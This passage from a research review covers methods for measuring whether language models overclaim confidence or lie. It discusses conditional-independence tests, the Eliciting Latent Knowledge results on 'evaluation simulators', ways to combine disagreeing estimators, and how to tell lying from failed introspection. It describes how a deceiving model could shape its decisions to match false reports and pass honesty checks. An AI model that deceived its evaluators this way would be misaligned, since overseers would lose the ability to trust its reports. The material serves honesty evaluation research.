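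A model can violate conditional independence even if it reports and acts on the same belief. Suppose its confidence in a diagnosis is 26% for one patient and 34% for another. It reports both as 30%, but makes the diagnosis only when its unrounded confidence is above 30%. The decision then carries information that the report lacks, only because the model rounded. Random error in the report has the same effect, as it did with Westfall and Yarkoni's heat ratings. Models tend to use only a few round numbers, so rounding could account for some of the violations.

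A model can also pass without being honest, so passing means only that the test has not refuted the reported beliefs. Yamin and colleagues note that an agent reporting random numbers and acting at random satisfies conditional independence, and that a sophisticated deceiver could meet both requirements by making its decisions fit its false reports.

### When is a reference measure a belief?

Herrmann and Levinstein's four standards can help evaluators judge these references. They proposed the standards for representations inside a model, but most of the reasoning also applies to behaviour. They argue that no single standard is enough to identify a belief.

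Accuracy means that the representation is mostly right about facts the model should have learned. A probe trained on correctness meets this standard almost automatically, but so does a probe that detects easy questions.

Coherence requires, for example, that confidence in a statement and confidence in its negation add up to 1. Sampling consistency meets this standard automatically. Yamin and colleagues used a harder test, in which the probability that a patient is ill should equal the average of the probabilities for each subgroup, weighted by how likely the patient is to belong to it. The models departed from this rule considerably more than a statistical baseline did, and the models whose decisions best matched their reports weren't necessarily the most coherent.

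Uniformity means that the same way of reading the representation works across subjects. Kale's probes did not meet this standard, because they did much worse on mathematics after training on factual recall. Neutral questions are easier to apply everywhere, which is one reason MASK suits so many models and topics.

Use means that the model relies on the representation to produce its output. Yamin and colleagues see their framework as a way to test this standard, but they only observe that reports and decisions are associated. Interventions, such as Kumaran and colleagues' changes to the hidden state at the line break, give stronger evidence of use. None of the evaluations above includes such an intervention on its reference measure.

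### Can training or testing on outputs secure honesty?

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* suggests a limit to what feedback on answers can achieve. It defines an honest answer as the value the agent considers most probable. Like MASK, this definition ignores degrees of confidence, so an agent that is 51% sure of an answer can give it without hedging and still count as honest.

In the paper's example, an engineer trains a model to judge whether code is correct. An honest model reports its own best guess, while an "evaluation simulator" reports whatever the engineer would believe. If the engineer labels all the training examples correctly, both kinds of model score perfectly on them. They differ only on code with a bug so subtle that the engineer would miss it, where the simulator reports that the code is fine.

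From this the paper proves two results:

- If the evaluator's mistakes during training follow a pattern that the model can learn, every fully capable model becomes a simulator. For example, if an engineer mislabels 5 of 100 programs in a predictable way, an honest model that judges them all correctly scores 95 and a simulator scores 100.
- If the evaluator makes no mistakes during training but would make some elsewhere, training may still produce a simulator, because nothing in the feedback favours the honest model.

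The second result shows only that feedback can't guarantee an honest model, not that training will produce a dishonest one. It also depends on several assumptions. Training must not favour any of the models that perform optimally on the training examples over the others, whereas real training methods may favour some, for example because they are simpler. The model and its developers must describe the world with the same variables, and each question must refer clearly to one of them. The model must also be right about what it observes. The paper adopts these last assumptions to make honesty well defined, and relaxing them would probably make the problem harder.

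The theorems are about training, but evaluators who see only outputs have a similar problem. If they can test a model only on questions whose answers they can check, an honest model and a simulator will give the same results. MASK's neutral questions don't distinguish the two either, because a simulator would give the evaluator's answer with or without pressure.

Evidence from inside the model could separate the two, and the paper suggests that developers could use it as feedback in training. A probe might show that the model represents the code as faulty while reporting that it is fine. This would be evidence of dishonesty only if the probe measured what the model believes about the code, rather than how hard the code is or what the engineer is likely to conclude.

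## What should an honesty evaluation do when the estimators disagree?

In an invented example, a model answers 1,000 questions and states that it is certain of every answer. Evaluators want to know how often it claims more confidence than it has. They estimate its confidence using sampling consistency and a probe trained to predict whether its answers are correct. For each estimator, they count any score below a chosen cut-off as low confidence.

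| | Probe low | Probe not low | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling low | 90 | 110 | 200 |
| Sampling not low | 110 | 690 | 800 |
| Total | 200 | 800 | 1,000 |

The model overclaims on 20% of its answers according to either estimator alone. The rate is 9% if evaluators count an answer as an overclaim only when both scores are low, and 31% if they count it when either score is low.

The estimators agree on 780 of the 1,000 answers. But two unrelated estimators that each rate 20% of answers as low would agree on 68% of them by chance, since 0.2 × 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.68. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement, corrects for this:

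kappa = (0.78 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.31

Kappa is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. The estimators therefore disagree a lot about which answers the model overclaimed, even though their rates match at 20%.

Evaluators could respond in at least five ways.

| Policy | Result in the example | Main assumption | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose the estimator that fits the claim | 20% | The claim has a clear meaning and the estimator measures it | A justification written before the test |
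| Give a verdict only where the estimators agree | 9% overclaimed, 69% not, 22% undecided | The estimators are right when they agree | Many answers without a verdict |
| Report every estimator | 20% and 20%, with 90 answers in common | None about which estimator is right | More computing and no single verdict |
| Fit a latent variable with error | Anywhere from 7% to 44% | The estimators' errors are independent | A third estimator or a second set of questions |
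| Compare the statement with later choices | Depends on the choices | The choices depend on the model's confidence | A second experiment |

### Choosing the estimator that fits the claim

"I'm certain" could mean that the answer is correct or that the model would give the same answer again. Sampling consistency measures the second claim directly. A correctness probe fits the first claim better, because sampling consistency can mislead when a question has several right answers, as the headache question does. Some of the 110 answers that score low only on sampling consistency could be answers to such questions.

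*Annotation-Efficient Universal Honesty Alignment* (2025) is a precedent for relying on one estimator. It measures a model's confidence on a question by the largest share of sampled answers that agree in meaning. It uses this share instead of semantic entropy partly because the share is more efficient, but efficiency isn't evidence that the share measures what the model believes.

In *Uncertainty Profiles for LLMs*, Guo, Tsai and Lin (2025) matched estimators to tasks more systematically. They distinguished four sources of uncertainty (difficult wording, an ambiguous question, missing knowledge, and slips while generating the answer) and measured how strongly each of eight estimators depended on each source. Choosing an estimator whose profile suited the task worked better than using the same one for every task. But they judged success by how well the estimators predicted errors, so an honesty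 evaluation would still need to show that the chosen estimator fits the model's claim.

The chosen estimator typically fails by missing a whole class of cases. *The Alignment Paradox* (2026) looked at answers to which models had given a probability of at least 0.95. Agreement among samples barely separated right answers from wrong ones, with AUROCs of 0.535 for Mistral-7B and 0.516 for Qwen-8B, because the models tended to repeat their mistakes. The entropy of the next-token distribution did better, at 0.686 and 0.732.

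Sampling may still be the right reference for honesty. A model that repeats a wrong answer ten times may be sure of it, and then "I'm certain" is honest. The entropy result suggests that some doubt remained in the token probabilities, but it might have been slight. Answers with probabilities of 0.96 and 0.999 are both close to certain, so a difference large enough to rank answers may be too small to make "I'm certain" false.

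Sometimes no available estimator works. Chauhan gave three models 500 unanswerable questions, and they often gave confident, repeatable, made-up answers. The best scores based on samples, token probabilities and another model's judgement had AUROCs of only 0.48 to 0.59. A probe on Llama-3-8B's last layer was also at chance, although an intermediate layer held a weak signal. Evaluators should therefore test their chosen estimator on the kind of question they plan to use.

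### Giving a verdict only where the estimators agree

If evaluators leave out the 220 disputed answers, the model overclaims on 90 of the remaining 780, or 11.5%. This figure is hard to interpret because the disputed answers are unlikely to be a random sample. Evaluators would do better to report the share of answers that are disputed and the range of possible overclaiming rates, from 9% if none of the disputed answers are overclaims to 31% if all are.

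Even this range assumes that the estimators are always right when they agree. Chen, Rambachan and Tamer (2026), in *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts*, show what happens without that assumption. They write about language models that label texts, for example as toxic or not, but their argument applies to any yes-or-no measures of a fact nobody observes. Suppose that at least a share r of the "overclaimed" verdicts and a share h of the "not overclaimed" verdicts are right. Then

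r × 0.09 ≤ overclaiming rate ≤ 1 − h × 0.69

| Agreed verdicts that are right (r and h) | Lowest possible rate | Highest possible rate |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 9% | 31% |
| 90% | 8% | 38% |
| 70% | 6% | 52% |

If evaluators know nothing about r and h, the possible range is 0% to 100%, because the same counts could come from estimators that are unrelated to the model's confidence. Chen and colleagues also prove that the range doesn't narrow if evaluators assume only that overclaimed answers get low scores at least as often as other answers.

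The missing information has to come from cases where evaluators already know what the model believes. They could put a fact in the model's context, as one part of the MASK benchmark does, and check how often the estimators agree on the wrong verdict. But the result might not hold for facts the model learned in training. Lewis and Torgerson (2012), in *A tutorial in estimating the prevalence of disease in humans and animals*, stress that a diagnostic test's accuracy depends on the population, so a test can be nearly perfect in one and poor in another.

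Evaluators could apply a third estimator to the disputed answers alone, a method medical researchers call discrepancy analysis. *Diagnostic test evaluation methodology* (Umemneku Chikere, Wilson and colleagues, 2019), a review of methods for evaluating medical tests when no perfect standard exists, reports that this method is usually not recommended because its estimates are biased. In the example, it would leave any mistakes among the 780 agreed answers uncorrected. Also applying the third estimator to a sample of those answers might reduce the bias, although according to the review this needs more research.

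Sending disputed answers to people would help even less. A reviewer can check whether an answer is right, but not how confident the model was. Confidence scores are also a poor guide to when people should decide. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, had people and models judge the same safety-related cases. People were right and Claude Sonnet was wrong on 12.7% of all cases. The researchers tried 260 setups that used confidence scores to choose between the human and model answers. Even with the best rule for each setup, accuracy averaged 0.3 percentage points below that of the better source alone.

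Abstaining from verdicts also makes it harder to compare models. The first model's overclaim rate could be anywhere from 9% to 31%. If a second model's rate is between 12% and 17%, evaluators can't tell which model overclaims more. Reporting only the overclaims that the estimators agree on would make the first model look better just because its estimators disagree more.

### Reporting every estimator

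Evaluators can publish results for each estimator instead of choosing between them, but all the results should cover the same questions. Ghosh and colleagues published results for three estimators in their audit. They had probe scores for 2,400 test questions, sampling scores for 2,451 and usable verbalized confidence for only 1,166. Only 842 questions had all three, so the overall figures would have been based on partly different sets of questions.

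Evaluators should publish the full table of counts rather than just separate percentages, because both percentages would still be 20% if the two estimators had no low-confidence answers in common. With three or more estimators, they should also report which ones gave low scores, not just how many. Chen and colleagues similarly argue that two positive votes from reliable models are stronger evidence than two from unreliable ones. When they applied their method to toxicity labels from three models, using each model's known accuracy roughly halved the range of possible answers compared with counting votes.

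The results also depend on the cut-offs. Suppose evaluators lower the probe's cut-off so that the probe rates 100 answers as low instead of 200, and sampling also rates 60 of those as low. The overclaiming rate falls to 10% by the probe, 6% by both estimators and 24% by at least one, although the model hasn't changed. Ghosh and colleagues' finding that models seemed to underclaim ten times as often as they overclaimed was mostly an artefact of the cut-offs.

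This policy requires the fewest assumptions, but it typically fails when people quote results selectively. A developer could quote the most favourable estimator and a critic the least favourable. Naming a primary estimator before the test reduces this risk. The policy can also require much more computing, since sampling ten answers per question takes about ten times as much as generating one.

### Fitting a latent variable with error

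Instead of counting disputed answers as undecided, evaluators can treat overclaiming as a hidden fact that each estimator detects imperfectly. Let π be the true rate of overclaiming, s the share of overclaims that an estimator rates as low, and f the share of honest statements that it wrongly rates as low. If both estimators have the same s and f, and their errors are independent within each group,

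π × s + (1 − π) × f = 0.20

π × s² + (1 − π) × f² = 0.09

These are two equations with three unknowns, so many solutions reproduce the counts exactly.

| True rate of overclaiming (π) | Overclaims each estimator detects (s) | Honest statements each rates as low (f) |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 87% | 13% |
| 20% | 65% | 9% |
| 40% | 47% | 2% |

The possible values of π range from 7% to 44%. They can exceed 31% because both estimators could miss the same overclaims, even if their errors are independent.

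Lewis and Torgerson explain how epidemiologists get a single solution for prevalence and test error rates. Two tests with different error rates have five unknowns (one prevalence and two error rates per test), but one population gives only three independent counts. Adding a third test gives seven counts for seven unknowns. Using two tests in two populations gives six counts for six unknowns, but this works only if the prevalences differ and each test's error rates are the same in both populations. For a language model, the two populations could be easy and hard questions, but difficulty would probably change the error rates too.

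The assumption of independent errors is the main weakness. Lewis and Torgerson consider it reasonable only for tests with different biological bases. Token probability would be a poor third estimator in the example, because it comes from the same distribution as the samples. Evaluators can add terms for shared errors, but each term requires another count. Umemneku Chikere and colleagues report that models with different assumptions about shared errors can all fit well and yet give different accuracy estimates, so a good fit doesn't show which assumption is right.

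*Estimating sensitivity and specificity of diagnostic tests using latent class models* simulated tests with shared errors. Latent class models that ignored the shared errors gave biased estimates, but they did much better than treating one imperfect test as perfect. This is a reason not to treat sampling consistency or a probe as the truth. However, the simulated tests had a disease to detect, while a language model may have no single confidence for its estimators to measure.

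Researchers already use such methods on labels produced by language models. *Debiased Inference for AI-Generated Data without Gold-Standard Labels* (2026) combines several imperfect measurements and relies on a similar independence condition. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) models repeated judgements by one model. The smallest model it tested accepted about 79% of wrong answers and 88% of right ones. If its judgements were independent, a majority vote over many of them would accept nearly every wrong answer. Repeating one estimator likewise reduces its random error but doesn't correct its bias.

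### Comparing the statement with later choices

Evaluators can also offer the model a choice that depends on its confidence. Suppose a right answer earns one point, a wrong one loses k points, and abstaining earns nothing. To maximise its expected score, the model should answer only if its confidence is at least

k / (1 + k)

The threshold for answering is 50% for a penalty of 1 and 90% for a penalty of 9. A model that is 60% sure should abstain once the penalty exceeds 1.5, while one that is certain should always answer.

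Suppose evaluators set the penalty at 9. The model withholds 45 of the 90 answers that both estimators rate as low (50%), 44 of the 220 disputed ones (20%) and 35 of the other 690 (5%). These 124 withheld answers, 12.4% of the total, contradict the model's stated certainty. The falling shares suggest that the model's choices depend on something the estimators also measure, though this could be the difficulty of the question.

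In the typical failure, a model's choices hardly respond to its confidence. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, varied the penalty from 0.1 to 100 and found that models almost never abstained, even when abstaining was clearly better. On a very hard set of questions with penalties of 10 or more, GPT-5-mini stated an average confidence of 67%, but its choices matched the best policy for its stated confidence only 26% of the time. Telling models to use their confidence when deciding made almost no difference.

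Wang and colleagues conclude that the models could express uncertainty but failed to act on it. They also acknowledge that a model's internal confidence might match its decision better than its stated confidence does. Either way, when a model nearly always answers, its choice to answer is little evidence of what it believes. Its refusal to risk an answer it has just called certain is more informative.

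A model can also abstain regardless of its confidence. DeepSeek-R1, for example, withdrew 95% of its correct answers in Cacioli's screen. Yamin and colleagues' test works when the model's preferences are unknown, but only if its decisions vary. Evaluators should therefore first check that the model abstains more often as the penalty for wrong answers rises.

### Lying, failed introspection or a different internal state

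None of the five policies can establish that the model lied. If it states certainty and an estimator gives a low score, there are at least three explanations besides a faulty estimator:

- **Lying.** The process that produces the statement has access to the model's low confidence, and the model states certainty anyway.
- **Failed introspection.** The model has a low-confidence signal, but the signal doesn't reach the process that produces the statement.
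- **Sincere report of a different state.** The statement accurately reports something else, such as the model's readiness to stand by its answer.

Evaluators can partly separate these explanations by changing the setting, observing the model's choices and intervening on its hidden states.

| What evaluators find | Explanation it favours | What else could produce it |
|---|---|---|
| The model states certainty under pressure but lower confidence when asked neutrally, while the internal scores stay the same | Lying | Pressure changes how the model uses confidence words |
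| The model states certainty in every setting, and changing the low-confidence signal doesn't change the statement | Failed introspection | Consistent deception, or a rating scale on which the model always answers near the top |
| The statement matches later choices, and changing one hidden state changes both | Sincere report of a different state | A single poor estimate of correctness behind both |

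In the example, evaluators could ask again about the 90 answers that both estimators rate as low, without giving the model any reason to sound sure. Suppose the model now states about 60% confidence on 30 of them and certainty on the other 60. The 30 answers may be lies, provided that the internal scores haven't changed. The other 60 could reflect failed introspection, a different internal state or a deception that the model keeps up in both settings.

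There is some evidence of failed introspection. Kumaran and colleagues showed that changing Gemma's hidden state just before the answer doesn't affect its confidence rating. If the rating process doesn't use the weak evidence of confidence in that state, a mismatch between that evidence and the rating isn't a lie.

Kumaran provides evidence that a model's stated confidence may report a different state, its readiness to stand by its answer. In Gemma 4, a probe on the hidden state immediately after the answer predicted whether the model would later stand by that answer with an AUROC of about 0.94, but predicted whether the answer was correct with an AUROC of only about 0.66. Steering the model along a direction linked to its stated confidence also changed how often it abstained. A model that uses "certain" to report its readiness to stand by an answer could be sincere and still mislead users,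 who will usually take the word to mean that the answer is very likely to be right.

Evaluators can't distinguish consistent deception from failed introspection using only the model's statements and internal scores, because in both cases the model always claims certainty, even when its scores are low. Intervening on the low-confidence signal helps only if the model's stated confidence responds in some setting. Suppose changing the signal lowers stated confidence in a neutral setting, but not when the model has an incentive to sound sure. Then stated confidence can depend on the signal, and the incentive prevents it from doing so. That would be much stronger evidence of lying than a low probe score.

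### Training the model to match an estimator

Developers could try to remove the disagreement by training the model to state whatever confidence an estimator gives. Cacioli tested a version of this on Gemma 3 4B in *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence*. The model answered 2,000 trivia questions ten times each. It was then trained to state a confidence based on how many of its ten answers to a question were right, from 5% for none to 95% for all ten.

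The pre-registered version failed. Cacioli kept only the 1,107 questions on which the model's most common answer was right, to avoid training it on wrong answers, so almost every target was 95% and the model saw hardly any examples of low confidence. Cacioli then ran an exploratory version with all 2,000 questions and a control that used the same targets in random order.

| | AUROC of stated confidence | Accuracy |
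|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.554 | 57.2% |
| Pre-registered version | 0.509 | 49.6% |
| All questions included | 0.774 | 49.7% |
| Targets in random order | 0.501 | Not reported |

The control shows that the improvement came from the targets and not just from practising the format. But the trained model almost always stated one of two confidence levels. It said 5% for about half the new questions and got 22.3% of those right, and it said 95% for almost all the others and got 77.1% of those right. Its accuracy also fell by 7.5 percentage points, so the training changed its answers as well as its stated confidence.

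Cacioli describes the targets as self-consistency, but they count correct answers, which requires an answer key. A model that gives the same wrong answer ten times has a sampling consistency of 1, yet its target in this study would be 5%. Cacioli therefore trained the model to predict its own success rate, which is closer to Kadavath and colleagues' P(IK) than to sampling consistency. The ten-sample score had an AUROC of 0.999 because it used the answer key to predict correctness.

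Li, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *ConfTuner*, trained models directly on correctness, without using another confidence estimator as the target. Their loss is the expected Brier score of the stated confidence, where q(i) is the probability that the model states i% and y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

loss = sum over i of q(i) × (y − i/100)²

This loss is lowest on average when the model states its true chance of being right. If that chance is 70%, always stating 70% gives an average loss of 0.21, compared with 0.25 for 50% and 0.30 for 100%. After training on one set of questions, average calibration error across five sets fell from 0.277 to 0.108 for Llama, but only from 0.378 to 0.287 for Qwen.

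A model could become better calibrated just by learning which kinds of question it tends to get wrong, so better calibration isn't evidence that it reports an internal confidence. Cacioli mentions the same possibility for the trivia study.

Training a model's stated confidence to agree with an estimator can't validate that estimator either. Suppose developers train the model in the worked example to state low confidence whenever sampling consistency is low, and training succeeds perfectly without changing the model's answers or internal scores. The overclaiming rate falls from 20% to 0% when measured by sampling, but when measured by the probe, the model still overclaims on 110 answers and now underclaims on another 110. Training on the probe's scores would reverse these results. Developers could also train the model to state low confidence on long questions, but the resulting agreement between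 stated confidence and question length wouldn't make length a measure of confidence.

An independent test has to use something that training didn't target. Several are possible:

- **Another estimator.** Evaluators can compare the statements with an estimator that developers didn't use in training, after measuring it again on the trained model. It should share as few components as possible with the training target.
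- **Changes in evidence.** They can make the evidence for an answer stronger or weaker while keeping the question the same. The stated confidence and the estimator should both follow.
- **Answers to the same question.** They can check whether the model states more confidence in its right answers than in its wrong ones when the question, and so its difficulty, is the same.
- **A difficulty control.** They can train a second copy of the model to state how often other models get each question right. If its statements match the estimator just as well, the match needn't depend on the model's own confidence.

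Coherence is a partly independent test. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) trains models to reason about their uncertainty, then checks whether they rate the same answer similarly each time and whether their ratings for mutually exclusive answers add up to no more than 1. If a model was asked what year construction of the Berlin Wall began and gave 0.9 to 1961, 0.6 to 1962 and 0.5 to 1957, it would fail the second check because the total is 2. The trained models came closer to a total of 1. But a model could pass by dividing its confidence equally among the answers, so coherence is better at exposing bad reports than confirming honest ones.

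### A reporting checklist

The best default for most honesty evaluations is probably to name a primary estimator in advance, report the other estimators' results on the same answers, and test the model's later choices if those choices respond to penalties. A latent-variable estimate is worth adding only if evaluators know what the model believes in some cases.

| What to report | What the advice rests on |
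|---|---|
| The meaning given to the model's claim, and the primary estimator, both chosen before the test | Judgement |
| Results for every estimator on the same answers, with the full table of overlaps | Evidence: Ghosh and colleagues had all three scores for only 842 questions |
| The cut-offs, and the results with other cut-offs or none | Evidence: a cut-off produced most of Ghosh and colleagues' ten-to-one ratio |
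| The share of replies with a readable confidence score, and the minimum share for including a result | Evidence that the share varies widely; the 80% minimum used by Karmakar and Chatterjee is a judgement |
| The average direction of the gap between stated and measured confidence, as well as its size | Evidence: Karmakar and Chatterjee found stated confidence 60 to 78 points above accuracy on a hard exam |
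| Whether the stated scores vary enough to be useful | Evidence that small models' scores often don't, from Cacioli; the pass mark is a judgement |
| The undecided share, and the range of rates it allows | Mathematics for the range; judgement about how often agreed verdicts are right |
| Whether developers trained the model to match any of the estimators | Judgement, supported by the worked example |
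| "Overclaiming by this estimator" instead of "lying", unless tests in other settings support the stronger word | Judgement |
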